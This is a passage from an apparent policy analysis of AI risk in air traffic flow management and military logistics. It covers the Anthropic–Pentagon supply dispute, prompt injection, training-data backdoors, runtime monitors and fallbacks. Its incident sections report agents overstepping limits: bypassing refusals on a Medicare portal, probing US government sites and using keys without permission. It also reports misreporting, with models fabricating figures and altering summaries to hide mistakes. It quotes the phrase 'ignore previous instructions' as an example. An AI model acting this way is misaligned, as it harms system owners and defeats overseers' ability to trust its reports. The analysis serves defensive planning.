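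A flow manager who learns the outcomes of 100 forecasts a day would take three days to notice the fault, while a supply planner who learns 100 outcomes a month would take about three months. These numbers are invented, and a large rise in errors would be much easier to spot. Staff could investigate after fewer bad forecasts, but would then waste more time on false alarms.

The delay matters more in logistics because troops keep using food and fuel after their supply system stops. Their nearest equivalent to a ground stop is stock, such as the three-week supply of fuel pumps in the earlier example. If the agency trusts its AI forecasts enough to halve the stock, it saves money but also halves the time it has to find a mistake.

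Exemptions would also be harder to manage in a war. The FAA was able to let critical flights continue in November because it was holding most of the others on the ground. If most of an air force's cargo flights are urgent, grounding only the rest would hardly reduce the work.

### Finding the cause inside a model

After the November outage, technicians found a feature that they could switch off on about 60 devices. Engineers usually cannot switch off the cause of a language model's mistake in this way, because they often cannot trace it to one part of the model. They could return to an earlier version, but they would have to test whether it makes the same mistake.

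A fault that depends on three elements, like Bedford's, would also be a problem for AI tools. If a fault in SMART appeared only when three particular streams out of its 200 or so failed together, engineers would have about 1.3 million possible sets of three to test, which would take two and a half years at one test a minute. They could skip many sets by showing that the streams do not affect each other, which is easier for a program with separate parts than for a model that processes everything together.

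Good records would therefore be even more important than they were in November. To investigate a bad airlift plan, an agency would need the data the model received, the exact version that was running, the answer it gave and any changes the officer made before approving the plan. Without these records, engineers could not rerun the case to see whether the fault lay in the model, in a missing weather report or in the officer's changes. Three weeks after the ground stop, the FAA and L3Harris were still arguing about access to the logs of ordinary network equipment.

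## When a government loses its AI supplier

Everyone involved in the November outage wanted the network back, and flights resumed within hours. A government can also lose an AI system through a dispute with the company that makes it, and then nobody is trying to restore the service. In March 2026 the US military ordered its staff to remove Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, but the order covered every use, including any in logistics.

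### The two disputed limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used special versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin lists these among the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

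Anthropic's terms always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

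Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

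Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Judge Lin dates that order to 5 March, which makes the deadline 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later appeals court opinion, dates it to 6 March.

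Anthropic's Claude stayed in the Pentagon's systems for months even though the Pentagon considered the company an urgent risk. Anthropic's lawyers called this a contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Claude's continued presence also suggests that the Pentagon could not do without it immediately.

### Two laws and two rulings

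Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found no sound basis for believing that Anthropic would do this, and concluded that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

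The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled by two votes to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the supplier's motives do not matter under this wording. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a future version of Claude that would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, because Anthropic trains restrictions into the model. Keeping an old version would not solve this, because the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining each contractor's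 use of Claude.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts disagreed about what caused the ban. Judge Lin attributed it to Anthropic's public statements, while the majority attributed it to the company's refusal to sign the contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic, by contrast, had openly enforced limits written into a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review article *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the majority's reading would let the government apply the label to any software company that can send out updates or cut off customers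 who don't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

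It is less clear how quickly the Pentagon removed Claude. In late September, more than three weeks after the 180 days ran out, ETV Bharat wrote that the ruling allowed the Pentagon "to continue to remove" it. The wording may be loose, or the removal may have taken longer than planned.

### Delivered models and future ones

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's main memorandum, claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence in court that a copy of Claude does not change once delivered, and that the company cannot switch it off or see the military's prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence.

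The government then put more weight on another argument, that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivering it. Anthropic's evidence doesn't contradict this, because it concerned the copy already in use, while the government's argument concerned the next version. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, but tests easily miss rare behaviour. If a model refused one request in 5,000, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing no refusals in 1,000 random tests.

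But any supplier of a language model has the same power. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

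Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits if officials called the company for permission in real time. If that account is right, the offer was impractical, since a commander can't plan an operation around a phone call that may end in a refusal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a broader case for the government, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system.

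Anthropic's lawyer replied at a hearing in May that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A supplier's warning that its model is unfit for some task is also useful safety information, much like the conditions stated in a safety case, and deleting it from the contract does not make the model more reliable. It is harder to decide whether the supplier or the agency should have the last word. An agency can plan more easily around a limit that the supplier states in advance than around one that staff discover during an emergency.

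### One quarrel, every use

The order covered all of the Pentagon's systems and networks, so a logistics office that had built its tools on Claude would have lost them, even though neither of the disputed limits concerned routing cargo aircraft or ordering fuel pumps. This is a common-cause failure with a contract as the cause, and running separate copies in separate buildings would not have prevented it.

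Trump gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, but many civil agencies acted at once. On 27 February the General Services Administration told agencies that its USAi service would suspend all Anthropic models immediately, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

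On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency needs to know its dependencies and alternatives before it loses the model. Judge Lin's temporary ruling came 27 days after the order, which is a long time to wait if an agency uses the model to set the next day's departure times.

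If the FAA had been planning traffic flow with the same model as the military, it could have lost its planning tool that evening over a dispute about weapons. Controllers would have kept aircraft apart as usual, but planners would have had to return to older methods everywhere at once.

### What else ties an agency to its supplier

Refusals can cause trouble even when the government and its supplier are not in dispute. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests bad intent. A disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, as a military planner does to ask how to ship explosives. The planner can at least see a refusal and do the task another way.

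An agency also depends on its supplier for updates. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model and has to train a new one to replace it, so an agency that wants one mistake corrected must accept other changes too.

The opposite problem arises when a supplier withdraws a version that an agency wants to keep. A delivered copy will keep working, but an agency that uses the model only as an online service loses access once the supplier retires it. Access also depends on whoever hosts the model. When the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, agencies that relied on that service lost them, whatever their view of the dispute.

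Staff and contractors also build their work around a model. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that the ban had frozen partnerships, disrupted workflows and left companies needing to re-engineer products for the Pentagon. National Law Review's lawyers warned that contractors might not know whether the ban covered a payroll tool that uses Claude, or another company's product with Claude built in. Some might remove everything to be safe.

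### Testing the replacement

Judge Lin described how the Pentagon and outside cloud companies check each new Claude model. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with set baselines and with human responses. A model from another company needs at least as much testing, because it may fail on different requests.

Suppose an agency uses a model for traffic flow, airlift and supply planning and will accept one bad plan in 1,000. By the method used earlier, it needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure for each function. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each plan, that comes to 1,500 hours. Five experts who can each spare 20 hours a week would need 15 weeks, out of the nearly 26 weeks in 180 days. One bad plan in each function would raise the requirement to about 4,700 tests per function and the time to 24 weeks. (All the workloads are invented.)

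An agency can save time by running old requests through the new model and comparing its plans with those that experts have already approved. If 90% of 3,000 plans match, experts have to review only the other 300. This works only if the agency has kept its old requests and answers in a form that software can compare. If nobody checked the old plans, a match is much weaker evidence that the new plan is sound, since Kim and colleagues found that different language models often give the same wrong answer.

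The software around the model also needs new tests. Instructions and data that help one model may hinder its replacement, as the extra history did in the beer game experiments. Reviewers also can't rely on what they learned about the old model's typical errors. A planner who knows that the old model tends to underestimate fuel needs in winter will look for that mistake and may miss different ones made by the new model.

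An agency with six months' notice that it will lose a model can run the old and new models side by side, and keep using the old one until the new one passes its tests. Without notice, it has to choose between an untested model and manual work.

### Keeping a second supplier

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon could choose from many other suppliers, but a supplier is a useful backup only if its model has already passed the tests for the job.

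Suppose an agency has a 5% chance each year of losing any one supplier. If the losses were independent, it would lose both of its suppliers in the same year only 0.25% of the time. But a single contract demand could drive both away. If a fifth of losses have a shared cause, the beta-factor formula gives

0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² ≈ 1.2%.

That is almost five times the independent figure, but about a quarter of the risk with one supplier. A shared cause is plausible because in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

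The main drawback of keeping a second supplier's model ready is the extra testing. If each supplier releases a new version every three months and the agency adopts them all, three functions require 24 rounds of tests a year instead of 12. Staff also have to practise with the second model, or it may be as little use as the broken backup line at Philadelphia. Giving each function a different model would take less work. The agency would then lose only one function if it lost a supplier, but it would have no tested spare for that function.

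A government that leaves a supplier may also have to give up a model it wants. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring, while the Pentagon was supposed to be removing the company's products.

### Holding a copy of the model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers and software can run the model. A government could buy a copy of the weights and a permanent right to use them. The Pentagon published a strategy for acquiring rights in military AI systems in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the strategy was conflicted.

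The government would have to pay for the licence, the computers, the security and engineers who understand the model. The model would also fall behind as newer ones came out, which was the D.C. Circuit's objection to a model that is never updated. That objection is strong for tasks such as cyber defence, where opponents keep improving, but weaker for flow management and supply planning. An older model can still turn today's weather and stock figures into a plan, as long as the agency supplies current data. Keeping the same version also lets the agency build up evidence of its safety over years.

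A copy would not have spared the Pentagon the loss of Claude, because the Pentagon itself ordered the removal.

| What goes wrong | With a tested second supplier | With a copy held by the government |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier ends the contract | Work moves to the other model | Work continues if the licence allows it |
| The government bans the supplier | Work moves to the other model | The copy probably has to go too |
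| The model refuses a task | The other model may accept it | The copy refuses too, unless the agency retrains it |
| The supplier retires a version | Work moves to the other model | The copy keeps running |
| The hosting company cuts access | Work continues if the other model runs elsewhere | Work continues if the agency owns the servers |

An agency depends least on its supplier if it uses the model only to help write conventional software, which keeps running if the agency loses access to the model. Even this approach was uncertain in 2026, when the trade associations complained that companies had no clear guidance on how to handle products that already contained work done with Claude's help.

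## Attacks, and AI agents that exceed their authority

An agency that keeps both its supplier and its model can still lose control of what the model does. An attacker might feed the model false data, hide instructions in a document it processes, or corrupt the data its developers train it on. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps, might also do things nobody asked for.

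A deliberate attack differs from an accidental error because the attacker chooses when it happens. Suppose a planning tool fails on one request in a million. An agency that sends 1,000 ordinary requests a day would wait almost three years, on average, for a failure. An attacker who finds a request that causes the failure can send it every day. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will perform against an enemy.

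### False data about aircraft and stock

Many aircraft find their position using satellite navigation signals, which are very weak by the time they reach Earth. An attacker can drown out these signals with noise (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver calculates a wrong position (spoofing). Crews usually notice jamming because the receiver loses its position, but spoofing is harder to spot because the receiver still shows one.

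False positions can also reach people on the ground. Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), and those positions normally come from satellite navigation. An aircraft with a spoofed receiver therefore broadcasts the wrong position even if its transmitter works. Standard ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them, so someone with a transmitter could report an aircraft that does not exist.

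Controllers can compare these reports with radar where they have it. A planning tool has the same protection only if its designers build in a similar comparison. For example, if the tool expects 28 aircraft at Boston in an hour when the airport can take 30, five false aircraft would raise the count to 33, and the tool would delay three real flights that had room to land. If false reports instead put real aircraft somewhere else, controllers would get more traffic than planners expected.

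In logistics, an enemy could falsify stock reports. Suppose 100 depots each miscount their pumps by about ten, some too high and some too low. Most of the mistakes cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about 100. An attacker who adds just three pumps to every report makes the total wrong by 300, although no single report looks unusual. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

Numerical forecasting tools and language models are both vulnerable to false data. A numerical tool can reject impossible values, such as a negative stock level, but that check would not catch a false record of three extra pumps.

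### Instructions hidden in text

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a language model will process. For example, a supply officer might ask a model to compare offers from ten freight companies, and one offer might contain an instruction, hidden from the officer, to rank that company first. The model receives this instruction along with the officer's request.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains why this is hard to prevent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article, which the centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, a stranger types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop this by making the database treat everything in the form as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes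 next, whether a sentence came from the officer or the freight company.

Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give the agency's instructions priority, or by marking which parts of the text came from outside. Blocking known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", is less promising because an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C thinks there may never be a complete solution, and that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. These attacks may succeed less often against newer models, but his argument is about how language models work, so it applies however capable they are.

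A purely numerical tool is not vulnerable to hidden instructions, because it cannot treat a wind speed as an instruction. If the FAA is right that SMART is predictive software, hidden instructions should not affect its forecasts. The vulnerability would return if a language model prepared SMART's inputs, for example by extracting runway closures from written notices.

Transcom's app for summarising diplomatic cables is a more likely target, because cables can quote people outside the government. If the app can only write summaries, the worst result is a misleading summary. If a model can also use tools, David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

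### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also poison the model before an agency receives it, by adding harmful examples to its training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker can poison a model with a small, roughly fixed number of documents. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. The 2025 team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

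Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data, each linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. One hundred documents did not create a working backdoor. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

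For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, a figure from earlier work, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

In fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage. This could affect an agency that fine-tunes a model on documents from contractors, although the team notes that researchers know less about how practical such an attack would be.

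The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model quietly send cargo to the wrong airfield. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it during training. A plausible but harmful plan may be harder to teach. The models were also small by 2026 standards. The team put the documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

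Ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor, because a model could pass 3,000 tests and still respond to a trigger phrase that none of them contained. A backdoor in a shared model would also be present in every agency's copy.

An attacker could also poison a numerical forecasting tool, but the 250-document result does not apply to such tools. They learn from records of flights, weather or stock, which the agency can often trace to their source. The main danger is that false data from daily operations will enter those records. If an enemy inflates a base's reported fuel use for six months and the agency retrains its model on the reports, the forecasts may stay too high after the false reports stop.

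### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website, though no attacker had told it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

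The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions.

The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI told the government that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

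Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contact with three other Australian sites, including the institute's, appeared normal and involved only public information. The documents released later support his account of what the agent obtained from the institute, but the agent also tried and failed to get non-public data, which is hard to describe as normal use.

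Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's security staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

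Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If an agent had altered stock records instead of reading statistics, almost 12 weeks of orders could have been based on wrong figures before anyone outside the company knew.

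### US government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no access to non-public SEC information and no changes to the SEC's systems.

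Some agents went beyond their instructions. In one case, they took public SEC information and posted it elsewhere on the internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In another, they found developer keys (codes that let software request data) at the Department of Education, but gathered only public information there.

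In a more serious case, Transluce, an AI research lab that evaluates models, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. The department found no sign of an effect on its website or databases, and OpenAI had not confirmed the attempt. Transluce also found unexpected activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at government sites in five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

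OpenAI found the incidents through its own review, while Transluce used data on the open web. Huamani and Burke reported that most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed by then was routine research on public pages. OpenAI still considered the problem serious enough to pause training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure.

Nine days earlier, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had introduced six reports of other unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. In one, a user asked a model for a company's earnings figures, and the model used access keys without permission to look for them. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A supply officer who asked for a depot's stock level could receive an invented number in the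 same way.

In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes. Such edits could mislead investigators who relied on a model's own account of a bad airlift plan.

### From research agents to planning tools

These incidents show that capable agents can exceed their instructions, but not how often an agent would do so in air traffic or logistics. OpenAI cautioned that its six reports do not indicate how common such behaviour is. The agents in the Australian and American cases were doing research with internet access, and the Medicare agent also lacked safeguards that a government would expect in a finished product. SMART, as the FAA describes it, is not an agent.

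A breach rate calculated over all runs can understate the risk, because most runs probably gave the agent no reason to break a rule. Suppose a review found ten breaches in two billion runs, or one in 200 million. If the agent met a refusal in only one run in 100,000, it had a refusal to get around in 20,000 runs, and the breach rate in those runs was one in 2,000. At that rate, a logistics agent that met 50 refusals a day, perhaps because it often asked for restricted stock records, would commit a breach about every 40 days.

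These numbers are invented. The true rate could be much lower, or it could be higher because a review counts only the breaches it finds. An agency could get a more useful estimate by giving an agent realistic logistics tasks in an isolated copy of the agency's systems, locking some of the files the agent needs, and counting how often it tries to get around the locks.

### Permissions that cross functions

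Attacks and agents that exceed their authority do more damage if one system is allowed to perform several functions. Suppose a single model can order supplies, assign cargo aircraft and change civil departure times. An attacker who hides instructions in a freight company's email might then use the model to delay flights into Boston, even though the email had nothing to do with civil aviation.

Shared permissions also expose every function to the risks of the least secure one. For example, suppose the chance of a successful attack each year is 5% for a supply tool that processes emails from hundreds of companies, 1% for an airlift tool and 0.1% for a flow management tool. If the attacks are independent and one model with shared permissions does all three jobs, the chance that an attacker gets in somewhere is

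1 − (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 6%.

The risk to flow management rises from 0.1% to about 6%, although nobody has changed how flow management works. An attacker who gets into the system can also disrupt all three functions on the same day.

An agent with broad permissions may be able to cause harm without breaking in. The Medicare agent had to get around a restriction, which gave the government something to detect. If an agency's agent already has permission to change stock records and flight schedules, it could cancel a cargo flight to free an aircraft for another task. The logs would show an ordinary, authorised change, so investigators would have to work out that nobody had wanted it.

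Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. A flow management tool may need to send information to airlines, while an airlift tool needs access to military schedules that would be useful to an enemy. An agent with both permissions could reveal a military route while explaining a delay to an airline. The agents that reposted SEC information did little harm because it was already public, but reposting an airlift schedule could endanger a crew.

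Agencies have a reason to connect the two functions, because a cargo flight needs a departure slot that fits civil traffic. But the airlift tool doesn't need permission to change other flights in order to request a slot, and the flow tool can plan for the aircraft without knowing what it carries. Separate permissions would limit the damage even if both tools used the same model.

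## Safeguards and who can require them

Separate permissions limit what an attacker or a misbehaving AI agent can do, but they don't help if the system's assessment of a storm is wrong. An agency therefore has to decide which failure it wants to prevent before it chooses safeguards.

### One stated use

An agency can make a general-purpose model easier to assure by specifying a single permitted use. For example, the FAA could state that a tool proposes departure times for flights due at Boston in the next six hours, and that a traffic manager approves each plan. The safety case would then cover the hazards of that job, such as sending too many aircraft into one sector.

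This mainly stops an agency from relying on evidence from another task, such as airlift. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, similarly treats a major change in an AI tool's purpose as a "significant modification" that can make earlier tests misleading. Agencies have to plan for a new assessment after such a change.

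Limiting the model to assessed uses makes it less convenient. A planner who notices that it also summarises runway notices well has to wait until somebody has assessed that use. She may not wait if the screen has an open text box, so a fixed form enforces the limit better than an instruction does.

Once the agency has defined the job this narrowly, it may find that an ordinary optimiser can do it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to consider whether an established tool meets their needs before they turn to a more complex one with AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with other American agencies and partners in six countries.

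### A simple check on every plan

A runtime monitor catches plans that break a limit the agency can state in advance. The usual design is called Simplex, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Complex software makes the decisions, and if the monitor detects that the system is nearing a safety limit, a switch hands control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The backup only has to get the aircraft out of danger, not fly the whole mission.

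ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this idea into a standard. It describes four parts that engineers must assure:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency
- a safety monitor, which compares the system's behaviour with set limits
- a recovery function, which provides the safe alternative
- a switch, which passes on one output or the other.

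The complex software can be a learned model or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. The agency can also upgrade it with less new approval work, which is useful if the supplier releases a new model every few months.

ASTM wrote F3269 for unmanned aircraft and says only that it may also apply to aviation ground systems, so it does not give a flow-planning tool an established way to get approval. The design it describes still suits such a tool. For the Boston tool, the monitor would count the aircraft each plan sends into every sector and reject any plan that puts a sector over its limit. A traffic manager using the old method could then take over, since ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function.

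The monitor needs good data of its own. In the earlier example of a storm over Boston, the flow tool forecast 40 landings an hour, but the weather allowed only 25. A monitor using the same forecast would have passed every plan. If it had also received a second forecast of 25 and used the lower figure, it would have blocked those plans. But on a day when the second forecast was wrong and Boston could really take 40 landings, the same rule would leave 15 landing slots unused every hour.

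In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) regard the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck for self-driving vehicles and similar systems. Designers normally forbid a monitor from using the learned software's output, but they derive conditions under which it can do so and still guarantee safety. An agency that cannot show that its tool meets such conditions should keep the monitor independent of the learned software's output.

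An agency might also want a monitor to recognise weather unlike anything in the model's training data. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), many such monitors are themselves learned. The agency would then have to assure a second learned model to check the first.

There is some evidence that simple checks can contain an untrustworthy controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, studied neural networks that steered groups of F-16 fighters. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The method requires no knowledge of how the networks work internally, so in principle it could also be used with a language model.

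An aircraft follows known equations of motion, so a program can calculate where a command will take it, but no equation gives the number of fuel pumps a base will need in a new war. A supply monitor could block any plan that leaves the base with less than a ten-day supply of pumps at the current rate of use, but it could not detect that the rate was about to double.

Giving each function its own monitor is not enough, because the functions affect each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) makes this point about control systems in general. Suppose the airlift monitor accepts a flight that leaves its crew only ten minutes of legal duty time, and the supply monitor lets a base give away its last pumps because more are on that flight. Both plans are within their limits, but a 15-minute departure delay would put the crew over its duty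 limit and leave the base without pumps. Somebody has to write a rule that covers both functions, such as not counting a part as stock until it has arrived.

### Deciding which layer has priority

An independent safeguard such as TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, can contradict the system it backs up. When that happens, the people involved need to know which one to follow.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) gave an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's gave one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's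 crew first received the TCAS instruction, and all 71 people on board died. The Boeing's crew had reported their TCAS descent to Zurich only 13 seconds before the collision, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

The BFU listed the crew's decision as an immediate cause, along with the controller's late instruction. It also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation blog article, a TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. In November 2003 ICAO changed its rules so that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

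Both layers gave instructions that night to keep the aircraft apart, but the instructions contradicted each other. Adding an AI tool, a monitor and a human reviewer to flow management could create similar contradictions, although planners would usually have more than 36 seconds to resolve them. The FAA could decide in advance that the monitor overrides the tool, and that a controller's refusal to accept more traffic overrides both.

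The right priority is less obvious in logistics, because a huge fuel order may be correct on the first day of a war. An officer should be able to override a monitor that blocks such an order, but should have to record a reason for someone else to review later. Leaving officers to work out their authority during the crisis would repeat the mistake regulators made with TCAS.

### Fallbacks and permissions

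A fallback protects against an outage or the loss of a supplier only if the same event does not also disable the fallback. An agency can check this by listing the model, data feeds, supplier and hosting company that the tool and its fallback each rely on, and looking for any they share.

Even one shared item can matter a great deal. Suppose a tool is down on 1% of days and its fallback is broken 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the agency loses both on 0.05% of days, or about one day in five and a half years. If a fifth of the tool's outages come from a hosting company that also runs the fallback, the figure rises to

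0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.24%,

which is nearly one day a year.

*GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failures is a software fault in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Different designs can still share mistakes, as the experiments with separately written programs showed, so a manual procedure is often the safest choice because it has the least in common with the software. But manual work is slow, so the agency has to decide beforehand which flights or shipments to drop when it cannot handle them all.

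A fallback also needs a trigger, because a tool that gives wrong answers on time can appear to be working. CISA recommends setting performance thresholds below which operators return to a system without AI. It also suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on the operator's own premises, without constant access to the internet or the supplier's cloud, and letting the operator switch AI features off.

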